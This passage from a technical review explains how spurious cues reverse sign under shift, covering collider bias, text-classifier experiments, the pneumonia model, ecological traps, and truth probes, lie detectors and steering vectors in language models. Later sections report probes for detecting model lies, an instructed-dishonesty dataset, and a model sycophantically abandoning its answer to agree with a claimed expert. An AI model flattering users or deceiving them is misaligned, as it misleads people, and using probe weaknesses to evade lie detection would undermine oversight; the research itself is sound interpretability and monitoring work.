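where each difference is the average for books minus the average for clothing. Changing *u* makes the covariance larger or smaller but leaves its sign alone. For a reversal, one of the differences has to change sign, or a third category has to become common. Suppose another site sells clothing and electronics. If its electronics reviewers complain more than its clothing reviewers, but electronics shoppers vote more generously, positive wording will predict unhelpful reviews.

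Selection can create a correlation between unrelated things. In another of Veitch and colleagues' examples, a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, the horror films in the dataset will have higher ratings, even if the two genres are equally good overall. When a model trained on this dataset has to rate all films, the genre cue no longer helps. The cue would change sign only if the new films had been selected differently.

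Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, worked out which filters produce which sign. Take two traits that are independent in the population. Let *p*₁₁ be the chance that a case with both traits gets into the data, *p*₀₀ the chance for a case with neither, and *p*₁₀ and *p*₀₁ the chances for cases with only one. Among the cases that get in,

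odds ratio = (*p*₁₁ × *p*₀₀) / (*p*₁₀ × *p*₀₁)

The odds ratio for two traits is the odds of one trait among cases that have the other, divided by its odds among cases that don't. A value above 1 means the traits are positively correlated, and a value below 1 means they are negatively correlated.

Suppose an agency has 400 photographs, 100 for each combination of animal and background, so the background carries no information about the animal. Two farming magazines each print some of them.

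| | Cow on grass | Cow on sand | Camel on grass | Camel on sand | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Magazine A | 80 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Magazine B | 80 | 70 | 70 | 10 | 0.16 |

Both magazines favor pictures of cows over camels and grass over sand. Magazine A tends to pick pictures with both a cow and grass, while magazine B readily accepts pictures with either. In magazine A, 80% of the animals on grass are cows, compared with 67% of those on sand. In magazine B, the figures are 53% and 88%. If we weight the two animals equally, the rule "grass means cow" is right 57% of the time in magazine A and 33% of the time in magazine B.

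The cue's sign therefore depends on whether having both traits raises a case's chance of getting in by more than the two separate effects multiplied together, not just on whether each trait helps. In magazine A, each trait alone doubles a photograph's chances compared with having neither, and having both makes them eight times as high, which is more than two times two. In magazine B, each trait alone makes the chances seven times as high, but having both makes them only eight times as high, which is less than seven times seven.

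The same thing happens with hospital records. In an example that Nguyen and colleagues take from the statistician Joseph Berkson, 3% of a population of 10 million have an inflamed gallbladder, whether or not they have diabetes. Among hospital patients, the figure is 4.9% for diabetics and 3.3% for everyone else. With different admission rates, the same population produces a strong negative correlation between the two diseases among patients, with an odds ratio of about 0.3. If a model is moved between two such hospitals, a cue could change sign even though the diseases are unrelated in the population each hospital serves.

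### Inverting the cue in nine experiments

Grunenwald and colleagues built all three processes into text data and then inverted the cue. Their classifier uses DistilBERT, a small language model with about 66 million parameters, to turn each text into 768 numbers. A linear layer then converts those numbers into an answer. They trained only this layer and kept DistilBERT frozen.

The first dataset has 100,000 Amazon book reviews, which the model had to sort into helpful and unhelpful. The second has 87,533 film descriptions, sorted into thrillers and romances. The third, AG News, has 127,600 articles on four topics: world news, sport, business, and science and technology. The classes were equally common within each dataset, so chance accuracy was 50% for the reviews and films and 25% for the news.

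To make the answer produce the cue, the researchers changed 20% of the training labels at random, then inserted a code word that depended on the label, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words like "the" and "of". The code word matched the label 70% of the time in one training setting, 90% in the other, and never at test.

In the common-cause case, each text had a randomly drawn hidden variable that altered some training labels. The variable also set the code word, with an error rate of 1% in one training setting and 10% in the other. At test, the code word always contradicted the hidden variable.

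For selection, they only chose which texts to include, without inserting anything. Typical texts, such as helpful reviews with high star ratings, long romances and short thrillers, made up 70% of the training data in one setting and 90% in the other. The test texts were all atypical. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Process and dataset | Chance | Ordinary training, before the shift | Ordinary training, cue inverted | Invariant training, cue inverted |
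|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer produces cue: Amazon | 50 | 81.4 | 11.7 | 67.2 |
| Answer produces cue: AG News | 25 | 81.0 | 41.7 | 79.8 |
| Answer produces cue: films | 50 | 81.2 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
| Common cause: Amazon | 50 | 86.9 | 50.1 | 63.8 |
| Common cause: AG News | 25 | 86.2 | 24.4 | 69.9 |
| Common cause: films | 50 | 74.0 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| Selection: Amazon | 50 | 84.3 | 54.4 | 72.1 |
| Selection: AG News | 25 | 92.6 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
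| Selection: films | 50 | 79.4 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

Ordinary training fell clearly below chance in only three of the nine experiments, with R scores of −122, −113 and −99. Two other results, 50.1% on Amazon and 24.4% on AG News, are indistinguishable from guessing. The remaining four are above chance, including 41.7% on AG News, which would be below chance on a task with two answers.

### Why six of the nine did not reverse

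In the common-cause experiments, the researchers inverted the code word's relation to the hidden variable, not to the true label. According to the paper's appendix, the hidden variable equals the true label in half of the texts and is random in the other half, so it matches the true label in 75% of texts when there are two classes and in 62.5% when there are four. The researchers scored the test against the true labels. If they built the test texts the same way, the inverted code word was still right on 25% of the reviews and film descriptions and on roughly 12.5% of the news articles.

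A model that followed the code word alone would get those scores. The trained models scored 50.1%, 62.2% and 24.4%, so they must also have used the rest of the text. The hidden variable also altered fewer training labels for the films. This made the code word a weaker cue, which may explain why the film score is the highest relative to chance.

"Inverted" also has a looser meaning with four news topics, because a code word that is always wrong still leaves three possible answers. In the selection test, where the cue was article length, the researchers divided all articles into four length groups and assigned one to each topic, from the shortest for world news to the longest for science and technology. They then tested each topic only on articles from the length group furthest from its own, so the science articles, for example, were all very short.

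The scores on these news tests more likely stayed above chance because news topics are easy to recognise from their vocabulary. The invariant models, which made less use of the shortcut, got 80% to 84% of the articles right in the same two tests, so models trained in the ordinary way also had a strong stable cue available. The looser definition doesn't explain the scores, because a model that relied entirely on the code word or on length would still have scored zero.

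Label noise also made a large difference. In a separate series of runs, Grunenwald and colleagues varied the share of wrong training labels. In the runs where the answer produced the cue, ordinary training with no wrong labels scored 41% on Amazon, 52% on the films and 81% on AG News with the cue inverted. With 25% wrong labels, the scores fell to 6%, 8% and 31%. The code words matched the training labels even when the labels were wrong, so the noise made the text a less accurate cue but left the code word as accurate as before, which favours the shortcut, as the threshold formula predicts.

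Noise may also explain the odd pattern in the selection results. In the same series, raising the share of wrong labels from zero to 20% lowered accuracy under selection from 56% to 30% on Amazon, from 75% to 42% on AG News, and from 54% to 20% on the films. The main results for Amazon and AG News are close to these noise-free figures, while the main result for the films is close to the figure for 20% noise. The results therefore don't establish that length is a more dangerous cue for films than star ratings are for book reviews, or that one of the three processes is inherently more likely to cause a reversal.

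### Gender and profession in biographies

Grunenwald and colleagues also tested a correlation that already existed in their data, between gender and profession. They used Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies labeled with each person's profession and gender, and trained the classifier to distinguish a mostly male profession from a mostly female one. The classifier did not receive gender as a separate input but could infer it from names and pronouns.

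Gender and profession are naturally correlated, but the researchers set the strength of the correlation and reversed it at test by choosing which biographies to include. A person's gender matched the profession's usual gender 99% of the time in one training setting and 80% in the other. At test it never matched, so all the nurses, for example, were men and all the physicians were women. The researchers also changed 25% of the training labels, because otherwise each profession's vocabulary would have been too strong a cue for gender to compete with.

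| Pair | Ordinary training (%) | Invariant training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *Similar professions* | | |
| Attorney / paralegal | 8.4 | 47.1 |
| Professor / psychologist | 22.5 | 79.6 |
| Chiropractor / psychologist | 33.9 | 77.4 |
| Physician / nurse | 35.0 | 83.6 |
| Chiropractor / nurse | 41.9 | 73.6 |
| *Dissimilar professions* | | |
| Rapper / psychologist | 39.8 | 79.4 |
| DJ / nurse | 47.1 | 91.7 |
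| Rapper / nurse | 52.7 | 87.0 |
| DJ / paralegal | 74.9 | 81.5 |
| Rapper / paralegal | 77.3 | 86.9 |

With ordinary training, seven of the ten pairs fell below 50%. Six of these reversals are clear, but the one for DJs and nurses is doubtful because its figure was within a few points of chance and varied by about 2.4 points between runs.

The five similar pairs averaged 28.3% and the five dissimilar ones 58.4%. Grunenwald and colleagues explain that similar professions share much of their vocabulary, so gender is one of the easier ways to tell them apart. A rapper's biography contains many words that wouldn't appear in a paralegal's, so the model can rely less on pronouns. This fits the threshold formula. Gender matched the profession in about 90% of the training biographies, so ordinary training should produce a model that relies on gender when the rest of the text identifies the profession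 less reliably than that. The wrong labels don't affect this comparison, because here they reduce the accuracy of both cues by the same factor.

But similarity explains only part of the variation. The researchers measured it as the distance between the average DistilBERT outputs for the two professions. Rappers and nurses are the furthest apart of all 160 eligible pairs, yet their score of 52.7% is barely above chance and 25 points below the score for rappers and paralegals. The researchers warn against expecting a steady relation, since the distance doesn't measure how often the biographies reveal gender. The ten pairs also reuse a few professions, with nurses in four of them, so they provide less evidence than ten unrelated pairs would.

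An extra test with six professions supports the idea that cues compete. With ordinary training, the model scored 89.7% before the shift and 70.6% after it, and only a quarter of its answers followed the inverted gender cue. Chance is about 17%. But this was a single run, and the task differed from the two-way tests in more than the number of professions.

### What invariant training changed

Invariant training did better than ordinary training under the inverted cue in all nine main experiments and for all ten pairs of professions. It scored between 63.8% and 83.6% in the nine experiments, and on the biographies it raised the average from 43.4% to 78.8%. For attorneys and paralegals, however, a gain of almost 39 points still left it at 47.1%, slightly below chance. In conditions like those of training, it scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ordinary training in the nine experiments, because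 the shortcut was useful there.

These results probably overstate how well invariant training works. The researchers chose the strength of the invariance penalty by comparing accuracies on inverted data, which a developer would not have before the shift. Their comparison of penalty strengths also conflicts with the main results for the common cause. In the comparison, ordinary training scored 75% on Amazon and 81% on AG News at 20% label noise, rather than the 50% and 24% in the main results, and it beat invariant training at every setting. The advantage of invariant training when the answer produces the cue, or under selection, is better supported because it appears in both sets of results.

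The method also needs training settings in which the shortcut's strength differs. When the shortcut was equally strong in both settings, the penalty had no difference to detect, and the result was the same as with ordinary training. Even a small difference helped, and larger ones generally helped more. The researchers kept the classes equally common throughout. If thrillers became more common than romances after the shift, the best rule for telling them apart would change, and a method that looks for one rule to fit every setting could not adapt.

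A last experiment shows that a strong invariance penalty can reverse a cue's effect instead of removing it. The researchers trained the classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, after replacing some actors' names so that Morgan Freeman usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. With ordinary training, the classifier scored 75.9% on unaltered reviews, 87.0% when the name agreed with the verdict and 57.4% when it disagreed. With the strongest penalty, the scores were much closer together, at 71.6%, 72.6% and 67.1%. On positive reviews, however, inserting Adam Sandler's name raised this model's accuracy by about 5 points, even though the name had usually appeared in negative reviews during training.

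### The pneumonia model

Researchers created all of these sign changes on purpose, but the ordinary use of a model could have caused one in medicine. In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could estimate pneumonia patients' risk of death, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project did not use its most accurate models, neural networks. On one of the project's datasets, the neural networks had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each cue a visible weight.

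Researchers noticed the problem because they were also testing a system that produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real. Doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be in serious danger and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used a model that had learned this pattern to decide whom to admit, the model could have recommended sending asthmatics home, depriving them of the treatment that had made their risk look low.

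This link does not fit neatly into any of the three processes. Asthma affected survival partly through doctors' decisions, and the model was meant to guide those decisions, so using it would have caused the shift. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals could not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care.

The neural networks had presumably learned the asthma rule too, and the researchers knew several ways to correct it. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what similar rules the networks had learned. For instance, if pregnant women had also received more aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowered risk. Logistic regression had also learned the wrong sign for asthma, but the researchers could see that weight and change it.

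Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on records from the same project, this time from 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. The model reached an AUROC of 0.857 and again predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected that these patients too had received earlier or more intensive care.

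The asthma case is good evidence that a cue can have a misleading sign, but nobody measured a model scoring below chance. Asthma was one of 46 cues, so a model could have endangered asthmatics and still ranked most patients correctly. The explanation for the rule also rests on medical judgment. The project's doctors describe it only as probable in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). They add that asthmatics probably notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier, and Caruana (2017) gives the same reason in the slides for *Transparent ML*. Patients would keep that habit even if a model decided on admissions, so part of the asthmatics' advantage might have survived. Without data on untreated patients, we can't say how much the cue's association with risk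 would have changed.

### Ecological traps

Animals also follow rules that can stop working when their environment changes. Many aquatic insects find water by looking for the horizontally polarised light it reflects. *Color polarization vision mediates the strength of an evolutionary trap* (Robertson and Horváth, 2018) reports that light reflected from natural water is about 30% to 80% polarised, while light from asphalt, glass buildings and black cars can reach 80% to 100%. The insects prefer the stronger signal, so they lay their eggs on these surfaces, where the eggs fail to hatch. Ecologists call this an ecological trap.

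Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015), in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*, distinguish two kinds of trap. In a severe trap, animals prefer the worse habitat. This corresponds to a reversal, because they would do better choosing at random. In an equal-preference trap, they choose the worse habitat as readily as the better one, which corresponds to a cue weakening to chance. Hale and colleagues suggest that animals that use several cues may be less vulnerable, since more than one cue would have to mislead them.

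A strange preference does not by itself establish a trap. In laboratory tests by Hale, Colombo and colleagues (2019), in *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection*, midges preferred to lay their eggs in water from wetlands with more metal pollution, but their eggs and larvae survived just as well there. Species also differ in whether they respond to a cue. Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies*, set out trays beside streams and pools in Mexico and found that some species preferred the strongly polarising ones, while most of the species living nearby were not attracted to the trays. Almost all the insects observed at the trays were males, so the study provides little evidence about where females lay eggs.

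The clearest evidence comes from an experiment that measured both the preference and its consequences before and after the change. Mortier and Bonte (2020), in *Trapped by habitat choice*, bred spider mites on tomato plants for ten generations. In each generation they let the mites choose between tomato and cucumber, and in some groups they bred only from those that chose tomato. The mites preferred cucumber at the start and still preferred it at the end, even in those groups. But by then they had adapted to tomato and reproduced better on it than on cucumber, so choosing cucumber now left them with fewer offspring.

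## Checking whether a cue's meaning depends on context

A cue can also change sign from one example to the next when its meaning depends on a second property of the input, such as negation. For example, texts often mention Paris and France together. This close association is a sign that the statement "The city of Paris is in France" is true, but that "The city of Paris is not in France" is false.

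If no training statement contains "not", association is a perfect cue, and adding more such statements can't reveal that its meaning depends on context. A rule that uses only association will then be wrong on every negated statement, because the right answer depends on association and negation together. The answer in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR task also depends on two inputs together, but their training data varied both, so neither predicted the answer alone. When training holds one input fixed, the other is enough to predict every training answer.

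The human brain shows something similar in its early response to words. *What BERT is not* (2019) describes a 1983 experiment that measured the N400, an electrical response that is stronger when a word doesn't fit what came before. After "A robin is a", the N400 was weaker for "bird" than for "tree". It was also weaker for "bird" after "A robin is not a", even though "bird" makes that sentence false.

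Researchers have studied this kind of reversal most closely in truth probes. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these activations, and a truth probe is trained on the activations for statements labelled true or false. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights define a direction and its score measures how far the activations lie along that direction. People hope to use truth probes to detect when a model produces a statement that it internally represents as false.

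In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) checked whether truth probes might only be detecting probable text. They collected 10,000 nonfactual passages, each ending in either the most likely next word or the 100th most likely, as ranked by the model LLaMA-13B. They trained probes to distinguish the two kinds of ending, then used those probes to classify factual statements.

The probes learned their cue from ordinary text, without truth labels. They did well on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, where truth had a correlation of 0.95 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave a statement. Negation reversed the cue, giving correlations of −0.89 for the Spanish statements and −0.63 for statements about cities. The probes scored below chance on some datasets, especially those where probability and truth were negatively correlated.

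### Why a truth probe inverts on negated statements

Probes trained on real truth labels can fail in the same way. Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes did not carry over to negated statements, and Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found that the activations of true and false statements differ along two directions. A general truth direction separates true from false in the same way for all statements. The other direction also separates them, but the true and false sides swap between affirmative and negated statements. They found both directions in several models, including Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B.

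The inversion follows from a short calculation. Let *t* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. If *g* is the general direction and *h* the polarity-dependent one, then

activations = *t* × *g* + *t* × *p* × *h* + everything else

A probe with weights *w* depends on *g* and *h* through its overlap with each, written *w·g* and *w·h*. To calculate an overlap, multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add the products. Leaving out everything else, the probe's score is

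affirmative statements: *t* × (*w·g* + *w·h*)
negated statements: *t* × (*w·g* − *w·h*)

Training on affirmative statements makes the sum of the two overlaps, *w·g* and *w·h*, large and positive, but the result on negated statements depends on their difference. If *w·h* is larger than *w·g*, the probe reverses and gives true negated statements lower scores than false ones.

For example, suppose the activations consist of only two numbers, with *g* = (1, 0) and *h* = (0, 2). Probe A has weights (1, 2) and probe B has weights (3, 1).

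| Statement | Activations | Score, probe A | Score, probe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 5 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −5 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The two probes have identical scores on affirmative statements, so testing on those statements can't distinguish them. On negated statements, probe A gets everything wrong and probe B gets everything right. Probe A has an overlap of 1 with *g* and 4 with *h*, while probe B has an overlap of 3 with *g* and 2 with *h*.

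The training method determines which of these probes we get. The simplest method subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones and uses the difference as the weights. With affirmative statements, this gives a multiple of *g* + *h*, which here is probe A. For any such probe, *w·g* − *w·h* is proportional to the squared length of *g* minus the squared length of *h*. The probe therefore reverses exactly when the polarity-dependent direction is longer than the general one, whatever the angle between them.

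"Everything else" may include a shift that negation adds to all activations. Like a badly placed cut-off, such a shift could raise probe A's accuracy on negated statements to 50%, but the probe's AUROC on them would still be 0.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) tested this account on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, using each fact in four forms: true and false, affirmative and negated. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. Vicidomini also combined the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements into a general direction, which had an AUROC of 0.954 on negated statements. The model's activations therefore did contain the information needed to classify negated statements, but the first direction used it with the wrong sign.

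The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415. A cosine is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. The calculation requires a negative value, because the cosine is negative exactly when *h* is longer than *g*. If true and false statements lie equally far apart in both polarities, this value means that *h* is about 1.6 times as long as *g*.

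When the second variable is known, researchers can check for this by fitting one direction for each of its values and calculating the cosine between them, or by training on one value and computing AUROC separately on the other. Vicidomini also found the polarity-dependent direction without giving the algorithm labels for negation. The method took matched pairs of true and false statements in both polarities, subtracted one statement's activations from the other's in each pair, and looked for the direction that accounted for most of the differences. That direction had a cosine of 0.959 with the polarity-dependent one and only 0.157 with the general one. It could not have emerged from affirmative pairs alone, so researchers must still think to include the second variable in the data.

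Bürger and colleagues built a lie detector on the general direction, and it detected simple lies with 95% accuracy and more complex ones with 82%. But they showed the direction to be general only across the variations they tried. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader suggested that the direction might itself combine several features, some of which could change sign in other conditions, such as French text. The reply was that the direction had carried over to new topics, new types of statement and realistic lying scenarios, but that the researchers couldn't rule this out.

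### The same model at different layers

Whether a probe reverses also depends on which layer it reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used 1,116 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and read the activations at the final full stop, after the model has processed the whole sentence. They then tested the probes on new statements of the same kind and on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

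From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements. On negated statements, the probes for layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. In the middle layers, the same training data produced probes that worked on both kinds of statement. A researcher choosing a layer by its score on affirmative statements would have had no reason to prefer layer 16 to layer 7.

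Poulis and colleagues then measured how much of the variation related to truth lay along each of Bürger and colleagues' two directions.

| Layer | General direction | Polarity-dependent direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 | larger share | smaller share, falling |

These shares agree well with the calculation. Variation along a direction grows with the square of its length, so a ratio of 3.8 to 1 at layer 7 means the polarity-dependent direction is almost twice as long as the general one, as in the two-number example. At layer 12 the lengths are equal, so a probe made by subtracting averages should perform at chance on negated statements there and work in later layers. Poulis and colleagues used logistic regression, which can weight the directions differently, so their probes may not cross chance at exactly layer 12.

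Layer 12 is also the layer that Bürger and colleagues analysed in this model. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction structure is a stage in the model's processing, not a fixed property of how it represents truth. At layer 7, the model has computed little more than whether the city and country belong together, and it combines this with the "not" later. Researchers who looked only at layer 7 might therefore conclude that the model has no general representation of truth, while those who looked only at layer 20 might think negation was never a problem.

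Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B. In its early layers, true and false statements about cities separated in one direction, and their negated versions separated in the opposite direction. In later layers, the two directions became perpendicular and then aligned. They also found that true and false statements of the forms "*x* is larger than *y*" and "*x* is smaller than *y*" separated in opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model, but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model.

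In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on eight Llama models using affirmative statements about six topics, then tested them on the negated versions. They counted a topic as a success if AUROC was above 0.5. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They argue that the failures occur because the weaker models represent truth inconsistently, not because of the probes.

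Some of the difference probably comes from the layers they used. They read each model at a single layer (layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B), chosen for how well it separated true from false statements. Poulis and colleagues' results show that the same model can fail at one layer and succeed at another, so failing on two topics at layer 12 doesn't establish that the whole model is inconsistent. The success threshold also counts AUROCs of 0.45 and 0.02 both as failures, although only 0.02 is a clear reversal.

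Some changes of context weaken a probe without reversing it. Poulis and colleagues tested statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on the two-city version of this task had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city version, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city version itself. The first probe lost most of its signal, but the sign did not change. A longer list makes the answer harder to compute but doesn't systematically reverse it, whereas adding "not" makes every true statement false.

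Text placed before a statement can also change the truth direction. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma compared truth directions with and without such text in four models. The two directions were roughly perpendicular in early layers and converged in the middle layers. This suggests that an early-layer probe trained in one condition would weaken in the other, whereas the opposite directions found for negation in early layers make a probe reverse.

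### When the context is an instruction to lie

In ordinary conversation, a true statement is also honest and what the user expects, so a probe trained on ordinary facts could be relying on any of these properties. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) separates them with an "expectation-inverted" dataset. The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct the request "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", followed by true and false statements. They labelled the true statements as lies because those statements violate the user's request for falsehoods.

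They also collected statements of five ordinary kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. In another dataset, on sycophantic lying, the model dropped its own answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. The same probes had an AUROC of about 0.55, barely above chance, on these lies and the expectation-inverted ones. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted data had an AUROC of about 0.28, below chance, on the ordinary statements.

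The AUROC of 0.28 is a reversal, but some reversal was likely because the labels are the exact opposite of literal truth. A probe that learned to detect literal truth from these labels would have an AUROC near 0 on ordinary facts. A probe that learned only whether a statement was expected should do well on ordinary facts, where the true statement is the expected one. The result falls between the two, which suggests that the probe relied on both, but more on literal truth.

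The AUROC of 0.55 is harder to explain. If probes trained on ordinary facts detected only literal truth, they should have reversed completely on the expectation-inverted data. They may rely about equally on truth and expectation, so that the two cancel when they conflict, just as a truth probe falls to chance on negated statements when its two overlaps are equal. Or the request to pretend may change the activations so much that the ordinary truth direction no longer carries much information. We can't tell from the AUROC alone which explanation is right.

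Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it did about as well on each dataset as the best probe trained on a single one. The negation example shows why mixing can help. The polarity-dependent parts cancel in the averages, so the average activation is (1, 0) for the two true statements and (−1, 0) for the two false ones. Subtracting the false average from the true one gives a probe that uses only the general direction and classifies all four statements correctly.

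Marks and Tegmark found the same benefit when they added negated statements about cities to their training data. Most of the gain was on negated statements about Spanish words, a topic the probes had not seen. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones also improved results on other datasets, none of which had a similar form.

Joint training succeeded, so a usable direction existed even where transfer between single datasets had failed. That direction may still fail in a context missing from the training mixture. Ying and colleagues warn that a broadly trained detector may miss new kinds of deception.

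### Predicting which probes will transfer

Ying and colleagues found a measure that accounts for nearly all the differences in how well probes transferred. An ordinary cosine between two probes' weights explained 56% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets (R² = 0.56). A version called Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which takes account of how the test activations vary, explained 98%:

similarity = *w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_B / √(*w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_A × *w*_Bᵀ Σ *w*_B)

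Here *w*_A and *w*_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how the activations vary individually and together. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A value near 1 means the probes rank the statements similarly, and a negative value means they tend to rank them in opposite orders.

The four statements about Paris show why the ordinary cosine can mislead. A probe trained on the negated statements alone would have weights proportional to (1, −2). Its cosine with probe B is only 0.14, even though probe B classifies both negated statements correctly. The activations for those statements vary along a single line, and the two probes' scores on them have a correlation of 1. With probe A, the ordinary cosine is −0.6, but the correlation is −1, which matches probe A's complete reversal.

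The same thing happens on a larger scale in real models. Each set of activations in the 70-billion-parameter model has 8,192 numbers, but Ying and colleagues estimate that the data vary in fewer than 100 effective dimensions. Two probes' weights can differ greatly in the remaining dimensions without affecting the probes' scores. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, the Mahalanobis version always explained at least 95% of the variation, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 1%.

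The measure is better for diagnosing a reversal than for forecasting one, because it requires activations from the new context and a second probe that already works there. Getting such a probe normally requires labels, and someone with those labels could test the first probe directly. The close fit is also less surprising than it sounds. If the second probe ranks the test statements almost perfectly, another probe will do well or badly depending on whether its scores agree with the second probe's or run opposite to them.

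### Correct labels that invert judgments elsewhere

In all these experiments, the probe is a separate classifier, so its reversal doesn't mean that the model's own answers are wrong. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with the models' own answers in six language models. Probes could read the truth of negated statements almost perfectly from every model, but several models used that information in their answers only after post-training, the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

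Laubrock also found a case where training itself inverted the answers, with the type of text as the second variable. The task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to a model's fine-tuning data and left the rest unchanged. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries. On chat messages, its answers became inverted and followed those of a probe trained only on news.

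Every added label was correct, so checking the labels would not have revealed a problem. Some property probably indicates AI authorship in news but human authorship in chats, though the experiment doesn't identify it. As with the affirmative statements, the variable that determines what the property indicates barely varied in the added data.

A model can have the same problem even if no one added such data. In pilot tests on the chat messages, four commercial models rated their confidence that each message came from an AI. Across five versions of the instructions, the smallest model, GPT-5.4-mini, had an AUROC between 0.20 and 0.34, while Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0.69 to 0.90. All four models called very few of the messages AI. A general preference for answering "human" can explain that, but not an AUROC below 0.5.

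### Steering vectors that push the wrong way

Researchers can also use a direction in a model's activations to change its behaviour. To make a behaviour such as honesty more likely, they add a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model is running. They usually compute the vector from pairs of answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, by subtracting the second answer's activations from the first's and averaging the differences across pairs. This is the same calculation that produced probe A.

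In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested steering vectors on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of two-choice questions, each set about a different behaviour. They calculated each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others from the same set. They measured how far the vector shifted the model's preference toward the answer showing the behaviour. They also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, and all of them produced vectors that worked on average.

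On about a third of individual questions, however, the vector had the opposite of its intended effect, making the desired answer less likely. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Because it never exceeded half, none of these behaviours reversed as a whole.

The training and test questions came from the same sets, so a distribution shift can't explain this. An average can point the right way overall but the wrong way for a minority that was already in the training data. Suppose the difference between answers is *g* + *h* for 70% of the questions and *g* − *h* for 30%, with *g* = (1, 0) and *h* = (0, 2) as before. The steering vector is the average of these differences, (1, 0.8). If its effect on a question depends on its overlap with that question's own difference, the effect is +2.6 for the majority and −0.6 for the minority. The average effect is +1.64, even though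 30% of the questions move the wrong way.

Braun and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this explanation, although they didn't identify a second variable that determines the direction. Steering worked better, and fewer questions moved the wrong way, when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. It also worked better when the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector. Researchers can measure both properties before using the vector.

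*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a longer follow-up released publicly in 2026, reaches the same findings and attributes them to the method's use of one fixed direction. If the way a model represents a behaviour changes from question to question, no single vector can match it for every question. The follow-up used the same model and the same 36 behaviours, so it doesn't test whether this explanation holds for other models.

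A probe that classifies well may also make a poor steering vector. When Marks and Tegmark tried to make LLaMA-2-13B treat false statements about Spanish words as true, the direction from a logistic-regression probe trained on city statements produced only 13% of the full effect. A direction based on text probability produced 70%, although probes trained on text probability were poor truth detectors overall.

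Ying and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 factual questions. Steering along most of the directions specific to one kind of truth increased the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. Steering along the general truth direction slightly reduced that preference, even though this direction had classified every kind of statement well.

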